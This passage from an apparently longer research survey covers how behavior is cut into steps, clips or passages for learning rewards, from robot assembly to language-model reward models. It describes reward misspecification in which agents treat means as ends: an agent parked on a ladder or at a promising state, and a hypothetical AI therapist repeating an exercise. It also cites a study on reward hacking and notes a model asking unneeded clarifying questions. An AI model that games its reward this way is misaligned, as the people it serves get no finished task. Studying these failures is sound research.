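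The choice of list may matter less than it appears from these numbers. Apart from discounting, the gains in progress over a complete assembly always add up to 1, however finely the user divides the task, because the sum depends only on the start and the end, as in the recipe with $h$. Finishing therefore has the same value under every list that ends with a finished airplane. The lists differ in the value they give to attempts that stop partway, and in how much guidance they give the robot before it can complete the task. Two quite different lists could both train a good robot, so we can't infer from the robot's success which list the demonstrator had in mind.

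Dividing the task into subtasks made progress easier to estimate. In the airplane task, with 15 labeled recordings for training, a model that estimated total progress directly had a typical error of 0.462 subtasks, compared with 0.382 for one that worked subtask by subtask. With 100 recordings, the errors were 0.359 and 0.311. In a model car task with up to ten subtasks, the error of OpenAI's GPT-6, which had no training on the task, fell from 1.578 to 0.524 when it worked subtask by subtask. But the progress curves used as the right answers were also built from subtasks, which may favor a model that works the same way.

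The effect on robots is encouraging but uncertain, because each success rate comes from only 12 attempts. When Cao and colleagues weighted recordings by Grana's progress estimates, the robot succeeded in 58 percent of attempts on both the airplane and the car, compared with 42 percent for unweighted imitation. Weighting by SARM2's estimates gave 33 percent on the airplane and 42 percent on the car. In a second round of training, Grana's weights raised success from 50 to 75 percent on the airplane and from 42 to 67 percent on the car. The researchers did not train robots with two different lists for the same task in any of these tests, although Grana would make that easy.

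### Inferring a program of subgoals

Methods that use stage labels start with someone's description of the steps. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025) try to infer that description, and the reasons for it, from one to three demonstrations. In their example, a person puts kitchen utensils into a pot, and the robot has to work out without being told that the utensils should stand upright and go in by order of size.

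The method represents an intention as a short computer program. Given a new scene, the program picks out the relevant objects and produces instructions to achieve something, do several things in order, or keep to a constraint along the way. A planner then turns the instructions into movements. A subgoal is therefore part of an explanation of the demonstration that must also work with other objects in other places.

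A vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, proposes candidate programs from the demonstrations. The method then scores each program as in inverse planning, using the program's prior probability and the probability of the demonstrations given that program. The probability of a demonstration depends on how sensible the overall plan is for someone with that intention and how efficiently the person carried it out. The method approximates this calculation because an exact one would take too long. It then gives the scores to the vision-language model, which proposes better programs, and repeats the process.

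Demonstrations can reveal whether an order matters. Suppose someone puts three utensils into a pot from smallest to largest in each of three demonstrations. If the order is part of the intention, we would expect it every time. If it isn't, and all six orders are equally convenient, each demonstration has a one in six chance of showing that order. Together, the three demonstrations favor the program that specifies the order by 216 to 1, before taking into account that it is more complicated. The evidence would be much weaker if the smallest utensil always lay nearest the pot, because an efficient person might have used that order anyway.

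People made the same comparison in the maze when they inferred a subgoal only from a detour. This comparison makes the method better suited than the others here to finding subgoals the demonstrator actually had. HIRL would mark a cut after each utensil in either case, because the hand changes direction.

The robot also has to apply the program to new objects and layouts, a stricter test than repeating the task in the original scene. A robot that had learned "spatula first, then brush" would fail if the brush were the smaller of the two. Zandonati and colleagues report that their method raised the success rate by 34 percentage points with one demonstration and 28 with three, compared with a vision-language model that planned without scoring explanations in this way.

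That comparison tests the whole method, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from getting the subgoals right. The method can select only from programs that the vision-language model generates. The planner in these experiments could only pick up, move and place objects. Like the maze models, the method can also mistake a habit for part of the intention.

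## People who compare short clips of behavior

Few people could steer a simulated one-legged robot through a backflip, but most can tell a good backflip from a bad one, so in preference learning people compare clips of behavior. The clips are already cut when the learner receives them, but learning from the comparisons still requires an assumption about how people treat what happens before or after a clip. If a clip stops while the robot is upside down, one person might judge only what the clip showed, while another might also consider whether the robot was about to land on its feet.

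### Adding up the reward in each clip

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used such comparisons to train programs to control simulated robots and play Atari games. A person watched pairs of clips of a program's behavior and picked the better one, called a tie or answered "can't tell". The researchers fitted a neural network reward function to these answers and trained the program to earn more of that reward. As training continued, the person compared clips of the program's latest behavior, and the researchers updated the reward function with the new answers.

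The learner assumes that the person picks clip $\sigma^1$ over clip $\sigma^2$ with probability

$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{e^{\sum_t r(s^1_t,a^1_t)}}{e^{\sum_t r(s^1_t,a^1_t)}+e^{\sum_t r(s^2_t,a^2_t)}}$$

The comparison is modeled as a Boltzmann choice between two whole clips. If the rewards in one clip add up to 3 and those in the other add up to 1, the person picks the better clip with probability 0.88. Christiano and colleagues also assume that raters answer at random a tenth of the time, which lowers the probability to 0.84.

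The method needed little human time. With 700 comparisons, the programs did nearly as well on eight simulated robot tasks as programs that were given the true reward. A robot learned to do one backflip after another from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

The clips lasted between one and two seconds. Christiano and colleagues found that the learner gained more per comparison from longer clips, but less per frame. With very short clips, raters needed a while just to understand the situation. Beyond a certain length, the time they took grew roughly in proportion to the clip's length, and the researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which this was true. On the robot tasks, single frames worked much worse than clips for the same number of comparisons.

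So clip length depended on the cost of the raters' time, not on any natural unit of behavior, and a clip could start halfway through a backflip. In the Atari game Q*bert, the program trained by human raters never got past the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suspect short clips of the game were too confusing to judge.

The formula adds up only the rewards inside a clip, so it assumes that the rater cares only about what happens there. Christiano and colleagues told raters of the robot tasks to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip", and they also told the Atari raters to ignore how the player had got into its situation. Researchers still use the formula. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, adds up a predicted reward for each step of a clip, although it also asks raters for the reasons behind their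 choices.

### Two clips with the same total

Suppose a delivery van is five steps from its destination and every step has a reward of −1. In one clip, the van drives two steps toward the destination, and in the other it drives two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the formula predicts that people will be indifferent between the clips.

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use a similar pair of clips to argue that people compare something other than summed reward. They also describe a car speeding toward a brick wall. A clip that stops just before the crash has a higher summed reward than one in which a car escapes a crash with a scrape, because the scrape reduces the reward and the crash is not in the recording.

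Their alternative is regret, which measures how far the behavior fell short of the best possible behavior from the same starting point. When actions have certain outcomes, the regret of a clip that starts in situation $s_0$ and ends in situation $s_T$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_0)-\left(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_T)\right)$$

Here $V^*$ is the value of a situation for someone who acts as well as possible from then on. The person tends to pick the clip with the lower regret. When outcomes depend on luck, Knox and colleagues compare the value of each decision instead of its result, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a mistake even if the ticket wins.

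Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a different score, the bootstrapped return. It is the summed reward plus the value $V$ that the person attaches to the last situation:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T)$$

For the van, with $V$ equal to the true value, the scores are as follows.

| Clip | Summed reward | Regret | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
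| Two steps toward the destination | −2 | 0 | −5 |
| Two steps away from it | −2 | 4 | −9 |

Regret and bootstrapped return both predict a 0.98 probability that a person will pick the clip of the van driving toward its destination. The predictions match because the two clips start in the same place.

If the clips start in different places, the two scores can rank them differently. Suppose one van starts 20 steps from the destination and drives two steps straight toward it, while another starts three steps away, drives one step in the wrong direction and comes back. The distant van does better on regret because it made no mistakes, but the nearby one does better on bootstrapped return because it will arrive sooner. A rater asked which clip is better could reasonably judge by either score.

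The scores also rest on different assumptions about what the rater knows. Marklund and Van Roy give the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. A rater who wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left will reappear on the right may prefer a clip in which it moves left. If the learner models this choice with regret and uses the real map, only a large reward on the left can explain it. If it uses bootstrapped return, it can attribute a high value on the left to the rater's beliefs and leave the reward at the treasure. Similarly, a person may like chess clips in which the opponent loses a queen only because they expect this to lead to a win.

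To do this, the learner needs clips that let it estimate reward and value separately. When two clips end in the same situation, the value of that situation cancels out, and the choice depends only on the rewards inside the clips. But when both clips in every pair start in the same situation, the answers again can't rule out any of the new rewards that the recipe with $h$ makes out of old ones. If the values change to match, the recipe shifts both scores by the same amount.

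Marklund and Van Roy prove that a reward recovered from bootstrapped returns ranks possible futures as the person does, even if the person's beliefs about the world are wrong. The proof assumes that the person judges every clip by one consistent set of beliefs about how the future unfolds, and that under those beliefs the end of the clip affects later events only temporarily.

### How people judged a delivery game

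Knox and colleagues collected judgments of a delivery game to find out which score people use. A van on a 10-by-10 map earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. It lost one or two points for each move, depending on the road surface, gained a point for a coin, and lost a point for a roadblock. Participants were taught these rewards as sums of money, drove the van themselves, and then judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After the researchers removed people who misunderstood the task, 1,812 answers from 50 people remained.

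They scored each model by its average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each answer. Random guessing has a loss of 0.69, the summed reward model had 0.62, and the regret model had 0.57. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 50, 54 and 57 percent, so regret predicted the answers better, but neither model predicted them well. Part of the loss is unavoidable because some people answered "same", while the models can only divide probability between the two clips.

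A more direct test grouped pairs of clips by their difference in summed reward. Within these groups, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more, with a correlation of at least 0.3. This is good evidence that people consider where a clip starts and ends, but it does not test bootstrapped return against regret.

The choice of model also affected the rewards the learner inferred from people's answers. Assuming regret led to near-perfect driving more often than assuming summed reward when there were few answers, though both assumptions worked with enough answers. However, Knox and colleagues had added a second batch of clips specifically to help the summed-reward model. Without that batch, its inferred reward produced worse driving than choosing moves at random.

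The participants in the delivery game knew the rewards and had practiced, which made it easier to think ahead. Christiano and colleagues asked their raters to ignore everything outside the clip. The game's results therefore show that people can take the future into account, but not that those raters did.

Marklund and Van Roy cite results from Christiano and colleagues as evidence that people's choices reflect future rewards. On the robot tasks, programs trained with 1,400 comparisons did slightly better than programs given the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward might be high for any behavior that usually leads to reward. But a simulated rater made those 1,400 comparisons using only the true rewards inside the clips, so they can't show that people look ahead.

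The simulated result suggests another way that means and ends can be confused. The learner's data show which clip was preferred, but not which moment in it earned the reward. The learner may therefore assign some of the reward to the moves that led up to a success, and so treat a means as an end even when the rater judges only what is in the clip.

### How value turns into reward

In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) analyze what happens when people choose between clips by bootstrapped return but the learner assumes they choose by summed reward. The result is simplest for the shortest clips, which contain one transition from a situation to the next.

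Suppose both clips start in situation $s_0$, and one ends in $s_1$ and the other in $s_1'$. The reward depends only on the situation. The person's scores are $r(s_0)+V(s_1)$ and $r(s_0)+V(s_1')$. The reward at the start cancels, so the person picks the first clip with probability

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(V(s_1)-V(s_1'))}}$$

The learner, meanwhile, gives each clip the sum of the rewards of the situations in it, $\hat r(s_0)+\hat r(s_1)$ or $\hat r(s_0)+\hat r(s_1')$. The starting reward cancels here too, and the predicted probability is

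$$\hat P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat r(s_1)-\hat r(s_1'))}}$$

With unlimited data, the learner fits the answers best when these probabilities match, which requires

$$\hat r(s_1)-\hat r(s_1')=V(s_1)-V(s_1')$$

If such comparisons connect all the situations, directly or through others, then $\hat r(s)=V(s)+c$, where the learned reward $\hat r(s)$ is the situation's value $V(s)$ plus a constant $c$ that is the same for every situation. The learner therefore wrongly treats situations the person values for what they lead to as if the person wanted them for their own sake.

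A person judging a longer clip counts the reward at every step but adds the value of the future only once. Marklund and colleagues write that the learner then recovers a mixture of reward and value, but they prove the exact result only for single transitions. Christiano and colleagues used clips of 15 to 60 steps for the robot tasks, so if those raters looked ahead, the learned reward was probably such a mixture.

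### An agent that never gets to the end

Marklund and colleagues show with a three-situation example that an agent given this mistaken reward can do as badly as possible, even though it is still rewarded for getting closer to the goal.

The agent moves among a start, a means and an end. At the start, each attempt to reach the means succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$. At the means, the agent can stay or go on to the end, and from the end it always returns to the start. The true rewards are 0 at the start, −1 at the means and $M$ at the end.

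Let $\epsilon$ be 0.05 and $M$ be 20. A round trip then takes 22 steps on average, 20 of them at the start, and earns 19 points, or about 0.86 per step. Since the agent goes on forever, Marklund and colleagues define the value of a situation as the future reward expected beyond this long-run average. In the table, the start has a value of 0, because adding a constant to every value makes no difference here.

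| Situation | True reward | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 17.3 |
| End | 20 | 19.1 |

The means has a high value because the end is only one step away. If the agent receives these values as rewards, it can collect 17.3 points at every step by staying at the means. A round trip would earn 17.3 and 19.1 points over 22 steps, or about 1.7 points per step. So the agent stays there, and its true reward is −1 at every step, the lowest possible average.

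The end does not have to be especially rewarding for this to happen. With the same $\epsilon$, the agent gets stuck whenever $M$ is greater than about 1.06, and the trip is worth making only if $M$ is greater than 1.

A learned reward that mixes true reward with value can have the same effect. When $M$ is 20, a mixture of 89 percent true reward and 11 percent value is enough to keep the agent at the means. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value, however small, will do this if the end is rewarding enough and the agent's chances to reach it are rare enough. Longer clips may therefore reduce the share of value without making the result safe.

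### When rewarding progress helps

Rewarding steps toward a goal can speed up learning, as it did for robots with long tasks. In the driving game Enduro, programs rarely pass other cars by trying moves at random. Raters tended to reward any progress toward passing a car, and Christiano and colleagues found that a program trained on the raters' judgments did better than one trained in the same way on the game's own score.

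Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, explain why the mistake can be harmless. They consider people who choose by regret and a learner that assumes summed reward. If the learned reward can depend on actions, it approximates the advantage of each action:

$$A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$$

The advantage is zero for the best action and negative for any other, so an agent rewarded with it maximizes its reward by always taking the best action. The agent also gets immediate feedback on each action, and simulated agents learned faster from this reward than from the true one.

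In the three-situation example, staying at the means has an advantage of about −1.9 and moving on has an advantage of 0, so the agent would move on. The problem came from rewarding the agent for being in a promising situation, whatever it did there. A reward that depends only on the situation is the same whether the agent stays or leaves, so the learner's choice of inputs to the reward can matter as much as how the person judges.

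In practice, the learner only approximates the advantage, and small errors can accumulate. If the learned rewards around a loop add up to more than zero, the agent can go around it forever instead of finishing the task. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to finish, even in a task where it should keep going. Knox and colleagues compared using the learned advantage as a reward with taking the action that has the highest advantage. In 1,080 simulated runs, which also used simulated preferences, the results differed in only 75, and 73 of those fitted a prediction based on the loops.

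According to Marklund and colleagues, treating value as reward is risky when the agent cannot often visit some highly rewarding situations but can often visit situations with high value and below-average reward. Enduro seems fairly safe by this standard, since a program that has passed one car can go on to pass another.

They discuss a possible real case from the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player uses a ladder on the way to a key. A program trained on a learned reward in 2018 climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. This fits the theory, since the program could be rewarded repeatedly for standing on the ladder but could finish the level only once. The behavior does not show why the ladder had a high reward, because the learner could also have credited moves that came just before a success in the clips.

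In their more troubling hypothetical example, an AI therapist asks a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder to resist a compulsion for one minute, then for longer periods. If the AI learned to treat each minute of resistance as an end in itself, it might keep repeating the one-minute exercise, because it could earn no further reward once the patient recovered.

### Choosing the clip length and training the raters

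A longer clip leaves less of the future to guess, but also takes longer to watch. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, analyze this trade-off for raters who add up discounted rewards inside a clip and estimate what will follow. Unlike the raters in the regret model, these raters only have to predict how the program they are watching will continue, and not how a perfect one would. If their estimates are off by at most $\nu$ and they watch $N$ steps in total, then with probability $1-\delta$, the error in the estimated value of the program's behavior is at most

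$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L\,\ln(2/\delta)}{N}}+\nu\,\gamma^{L-1}$$

Here $L$ is the number of steps in a clip. As $L$ increases, the first term grows because longer clips mean fewer comparisons, while the second shrinks because the uncertain future starts later and is discounted more. With a discount factor of 0.99, increasing $L$ from 5 to 50 reduces the second term by 36 percent but makes the first about 3.2 times as large.

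Assmus and colleagues tested this on a simulated running robot with clips of 5 to 40 steps. The best clips were longer when the rater could watch more steps in total, which fits the formula. The raters were simulated and answered from the true reward, so the experiment does not show what length suits people. The formula also depends only on length, but someone watching a real task might predict the future much better from a clip that ends at a natural boundary than from one that stops a moment earlier.

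Another approach is to change how people judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a version of the delivery game. The researchers first showed some people each clip's summed reward and others its regret, without telling them to use the number. Each group's answers followed the score it saw more closely than did the answers of people who saw neither.

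That would be impossible in most real uses, because nobody knows the true reward beforehand. The researchers therefore taught new participants to calculate one of the scores and judge clips by it. Each group had ten people, who judged 50 pairs each. Both kinds of training again brought people's answers closer to the intended model, by a statistically significant amount.

Training people had a mixed effect on the learned rewards. After people were trained to judge clips by regret, an algorithm based on the assumption that they did so found a reward that produced near-perfect driving more often than it did with untrained people. After training in summed reward, the algorithm based on summed reward did comparatively badly, even though people's judgments fit its assumption better than before training.

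Earlier work by Knox and colleagues suggests one possible reason. If two clips are equally long, adding the same number to the reward of every step changes both totals equally, so the learner cannot infer that number from people's answers, even if they follow the summed-reward model perfectly. But the number can determine whether finishing the task is worthwhile. A van that receives a reward of −1 per step should reach its destination quickly, but if the reward is +1 per step, it should keep driving. Knox and colleagues' 2023 paper recommends continuing clips past the end of a task with steps that have zero reward, which helps to determine the missing number.

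The training also has to carry over to other tasks. In another experiment, people trained on the delivery game judged clips of a spaceship, with different rewards. Those trained to judge by summed reward still did so more than untrained people, but regret training had no significant effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that participants were tired, because those who had learned about regret reported more trouble concentrating. Changing only the wording of the question also influenced the answers, but the effect was significant only for some models in some settings.

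These results make it harder to treat a choice between clips as a direct report of what someone wants. The researchers had taught everyone in the delivery game the same rewards, yet people chose differently depending on what they had learned to count when comparing clips. Training raters to ignore what would happen after a clip ends makes the learner's assumption about their choices more accurate, but the designer loses whatever the raters know about which situations lead to success.

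### Ratings of divided experiences

All three scores assume that a person adds up the moments of a clip in a consistent way. Psychological research on longer experiences gives some reason to doubt this. When people rate a whole experience, their rating usually depends on whether it got better or worse, as well as on how good it was on average. In experiments published in 2000 and 2003, Dan Ariely and Gal Zauberman found that dividing an experience into separate parts made this trend matter less to the overall rating and the average of the parts matter more.

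Suppose three moments have rewards of 1, 2 and 3. The rewards sum to 6 whether they rise or fall, with or without pauses between them. But a person might rate the rising sequence higher than the falling one when there are no pauses, and rate the two more similarly when there are. If that person rated clips in the same way, the learner could infer different rewards from the same behavior depending on how the experimenter presented it.

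A rater who likes improvement is also easy to mistake for one who is thinking ahead. A van that drives toward its destination shows improvement, so a person might prefer that clip without considering what happens next. This could partly explain Knox and colleagues' finding that people favor clips in which the van's prospects improve. A short pause in the middle of each clip might help separate the two explanations. The pause should weaken a preference based on the trend, but a rater who is thinking about the rest of the journey has no reason to change their answer, because the van still ends up in the same place.

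## Steps and passages in the training of language models

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers often improve these replies by preference learning, in which people choose between whole replies. The reward function learned from these choices, called a reward model, could score a token, a passage of a few words, a step of reasoning, a reply or a whole conversation.

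A single score for a whole reply doesn't show which sentence made it good. Scores for single tokens do, but tokens are arbitrary units. *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (2026) points out that changing a capital letter or punctuation mark can turn the same word into a different token. If the credit for a step of reasoning is the value after it minus the value before it, the total is the same however finely the step is divided, just as the gains in progress over a complete airplane assembly always add up to 1. If each part is instead judged right or wrong separately, the total can depend on how the step is divided.

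### One corrected mistake, scored three ways

Suppose someone has four boxes of six pens and gives away five pens. A model works out how many are left:

1. There are 4 boxes with 6 pens each.
2. That makes 4 × 6 = 26 pens.
3. No, 4 × 6 is 24.
4. Giving away 5 leaves 24 − 5 = 19.

The first three lines form one paragraph and the last line forms another. A reward model gives each unit a probability of being correct, 0.95 if it looks right and 0.1 if it looks wrong, and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. The solution gets 0.09 when scored by line. It gets 0.90 when scored by paragraph, if a paragraph counts as right when it ends with the right number. It gets 0.95 when scored by its final answer alone.

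Suppose a second solution has four vague lines in two paragraphs and reaches a wrong answer. If each line and each paragraph gets 0.7, the solution scores 0.24 by line and 0.49 by paragraph. A program that picks the higher-scoring solution will then choose the wrong one if it scores by line and the right one if it scores by paragraph. Still, the first solution's low score by line is not simply an error, because the corrected slip matters to a teacher looking for a model answer, though not to someone who only wants to know the number of pens.

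Multiplying the step scores also penalizes dividing a solution into more steps. If every step scores 0.95, a solution divided into five steps scores 0.77, and the same solution divided into 20 steps scores 0.36. The penalty is smaller if the reward model gives higher scores to smaller steps.

### People's labels for each step

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) compared reward models trained on final answers with ones trained on labels for each step of a math solution. To make the steps easy to separate, they first trained the language model to write each one on a new line. People then labeled a step negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable, neutral if it was acceptable but made no progress, and positive if it was acceptable and made progress. The training set had 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

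The researchers tested each reward model by having it pick one of many solutions to each of 500 problems. The model trained on steps picked a correct solution 78.2 percent of the time, well ahead of the model trained on answers. On recent science and math exams, it scored 72.9 percent and the other model scored 63.8 percent. The two models had different training data, but training on steps also worked better in a smaller experiment where both kinds of reward model learned from the same solutions, which the large step-trained model labeled in place of people.

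The results of Lightman and colleagues are good evidence that step labels help a reward model find mistakes. But they measured success by correct final answers, so the results do not show that the learned reward is closer to what people want from a solution. They argue that rewarding reasoning that people endorse is safer, but they did not test this by training a language model on the reward.

Judging steps also had a weakness. In an early round of labeling, solutions grew one approved step at a time and often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made no progress.

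### Wrong steps that turn out well

Labelers stopped at the first negative step, which saved work and simplified the comparison with final answers. In the pens example, they would mark line 2 as wrong and never reach the correction. Stopping there does more harm with newer reasoning models, which often recover from their mistakes, than with models that rarely do.

Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, tested three existing step-level reward models on solutions that all reached the right answer. The best one accepted 98 percent of the solutions without mistakes and 88 percent of those with a corrected mistake. For another, the figures were 79 and 27 percent. Yang and colleagues treat the drop as a failure. However, Lightman defines a solution's score as the probability that every step is correct, so under that definition a reward model should reject a solution with a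 wrong step even if a later step corrects it.

Their own rules mark a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake, and as right if it corrects the mistake or starts a new, sound approach. A language model applies the rules, so people no longer have to label every step. A common alternative, also automatic, is to have a model continue several times from each step and count the step as right if any continuation reaches the correct answer. The methods label the pens solution differently:

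| Source of labels | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 | Line 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, stopping at the first mistake | Right | Wrong | None | None |
| Sampled continuations | Right | Probably right | Right | Right |
| Rules of Yang and colleagues | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |

Line 2 probably passes when it is judged by sampled continuations because a capable model can recover from it. The labels also depend on which model writes the continuations. Two models gave the same label to only 79 percent of steps. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) tries to repair such labels by having a language model judge whether later reasoning had to fix a flaw in the step.

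Yang and colleagues also changed the divisions between steps, because they found that blank lines often split up closely related ideas. They had a language model regroup the text by meaning and trained the model that writes solutions to use the new divisions. Their reward model then picked a correct solution to 81.6 percent of 500 problems, compared with 77.8 percent for the next best reward model. That comparison mixes the effects of divisions, labels and data. When they kept the solutions and divisions the same and changed only the labels, labeling by their rules gave 78.6 percent and labeling by sampled continuations gave 76.0 percent.

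Proof-checking software is another source of labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses it to train a reward model that reads proofs in ordinary language. Careful labels still matter most when the task is to locate the first mistake. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) found that a reward model trained on automatically guessed step labels did very badly on a test of this skill.

### Steps that end where the model is unsure

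Researchers don't agree on what a reasoning step is. *TRACES* (2026) lists four common approaches, from cutting at every token or sentence to asking a model to divide its own output. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) cuts the text after a fixed number of tokens, then moves each cut to the next line break. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes defining a step as an often overlooked problem, especially for computer code, where a single line may mean little without the lines around it.

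Small formatting differences can have large effects. In *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), the instructions asked models to put each step on its own line, but the program that separated the steps looked for blank lines. This rule excluded between 0 and 14 percent of the solutions, depending on the model. A model can also change how it divides its responses into steps during training. *ExpRL* (2026) rewarded a model for steps that it separated with a special marker, and afterwards many of its responses contained one marker or none, mostly because of a penalty on long responses.

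*AdaptiveStep* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) ends a step at each of the 2 percent of tokens that the model chose with the least confidence, instead of at markers. Event segmentation theory similarly holds that viewers feel a boundary when their predictions fail, but here the uncertainty is in the model writing the text, not in its audience. Only 2.7 percent of the cuts in math solutions fell at line breaks. In computer code, 80 percent fell in comments, mostly ones that planned the next lines, so some of the cuts seem to mark decisions.

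The baselines were Math-Shepherd and ER-PRM, two earlier reward models that score solutions at line breaks. Each reward model picked one of 64 solutions to each grade-school math problem, and the measure was again how often the answer was correct. One version of AdaptiveStep scored 90.5 percent, compared with 88.7 for ER-PRM. Another version, built on a different language model, scored 85.8, slightly below Math-Shepherd's 86.5. AdaptiveStep's training data cost less than 70 percent as much to produce as the data for either baseline.

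That saving is useful, but the baselines also used different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the cuts. Liu and colleagues then had their reward models score solutions at five random positions instead of at the uncertain tokens. The results were 90.2 and 87.0 percent, about as good as before. Low-confidence cuts may have helped during training, but the reward models could score finished solutions well without them.

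### Rewards for passages

Ordinary replies often have neither steps nor a correct answer. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore infers rewards for passages using only people's choices between whole replies. It starts a new passage wherever a language model's uncertainty about the next token, measured by entropy, exceeds 1.75. The reward model scores each passage, and the reply's score is the average. Training uses the same comparison formula as for clips to adjust the passage scores so that preferred replies tend to have higher averages.

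The same small language model was trained with four different units. GPT-4 models then judged each version's replies on two standard sets of requests. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each version won, with the AlpacaEval figures adjusted for length.

| Unit of reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Whole reply | 27.1 | 31.3 |
| Sentence (also ending at commas and colons) | 25.6 | 32.8 |
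| Passage | 31.1 | 34.0 |
| Token | 27.8 | 27.2 |

Passages did best on both, and they also beat whole replies and tokens with two other starting models. They seem to do better because they make training easier. When Yin and colleagues used the passage reward model to give each whole reply a single score, the results fell to 27.2 and 30.9, about the same as with an ordinary reward model. If passages had taught the reward model more about which replies people prefer, this version should also have beaten the ordinary one.

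The passage method also depends heavily on how the rewards are rescaled. With simpler rescaling, or none, its AlpacaEval result dropped to between 17 and 20, a bigger change than any caused by the choice of unit. This may be because the reward model learns from averages, while the language model is trained to maximize a sum. Adding two passages worth 1 point each to three worth 2 points each lowers the average from 2 to 1.6 but raises the total from 6 to 8, so without suitable rescaling the language model can be rewarded for padding.

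There is no evidence that either method of dividing text by uncertainty brings the learned reward closer to what people want. AdaptiveStep's tests count correct answers, and the passage tests rely on the judgments of other language models. The closest evidence about the reward itself is a single example in which a model repeats the same sentences about earthquakes. The passage reward model gives the repeats low scores, while the token reward model still gives parts of them high scores. Most readers would also rate the repeats low.

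### Single replies and whole conversations

When people judge conversations, the unit they compare can change their judgments. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compared a chatbot trained on dialogue with one trained only on Reddit posts. When people chose between the bots' replies at every turn, the dialogue-trained bot sounded more human in 93 percent of conversations. The figure was 54 percent when people compared whole conversations.

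Part of the gap comes from the method. The first group talked to the bots, while the second read other people's conversations. The 93 percent also counts a conversation as won if the bot won most of its turns, and counting turns separately gives 84 percent. Whole conversations were not always less sensitive than single turns. When two bots of different sizes were compared, the larger one scored 61 percent on whole conversations and 54 percent on single turns.

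Good replies also don't guarantee a good conversation. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025) simulated conversations in which individually acceptable replies could add up to a harmful exchange over five turns. Averaging the scores of a conversation's replies does not solve this. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a model on such averages, and that model exploited the reward model with the same patterns as one trained on single replies.

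Most preference data give a reward model little chance to learn about whole conversations because, according to Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *MUSIC*, the two options usually differ only in the last reply. They generated 31,000 pairs of conversations in which one got worse instructions at every turn, and added these to 73,000 ordinary pairs. They then compared a reward model trained on the combined data with one trained on the ordinary pairs alone, using each to choose replies throughout three-turn conversations. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the conversations guided by the model trained on the combined data. But Gemini had also written the training conversations, so that model may have learned Gemini's preferences rather than people's.

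*SDPO* (Ma, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested training on stretches of conversation, which can be longer than a single turn but shorter than the whole conversation. In simulated negotiations and other social tasks, GPT-4o found a turn where a model had gone wrong and selected a stretch of a better conversation starting at that point. GPT-4o also rated how well the characters achieved their goals and got along. These ratings averaged 5.34 for training on single turns, 5.43 and 5.45 for two methods that used whole conversations, and 5.63 for training on stretches. Ma and colleagues reason that a failed conversation contains many harmless turns, which training on the whole conversation wrongly discourages. However, the whole-conversation methods also learned from different samples, and GPT-4o both selected the stretches and judged the results.

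Another approach scores a single reply by the conversation it leads to. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) simulates up to three more turns with an artificial user, then scores the whole exchange for success at the task, brevity and engagement. In one example, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code based on several guesses, and another asks what the user needs. The code scores higher when each reply is judged alone, but the questions score much higher when the simulated turns are included. In simulated document editing, training on these look-ahead scores gave better documents and shorter conversations than training on scores for single replies.

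Questions are a means to a better answer, so rewarding them can go wrong, as rewarding any means can. On a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53 percent of ambiguous questions, up from 16 percent before training. It also did so on 28 percent of clear questions, up from 10 percent. The engagement score may have contributed, since it can reward a question whether or not the answer is useful.

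Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write documents with an AI assistant. Satisfaction was 17.6 percent higher with the trained model than with the original, and people spent 10.4 percent less time. The study also compared the trained model with the original model instructed to ask questions. No participant used a model trained on scores for single replies, so the study shows that people liked the trained model, but not that scoring whole conversations brought the reward closer to what they wanted.

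## What could show that one way of cutting is right

It is hard to show that a way of dividing behavior matches what the demonstrator wanted, because different divisions can lead us to infer different rewards that predict exactly the same behavior.

### Bonuses that cancel out

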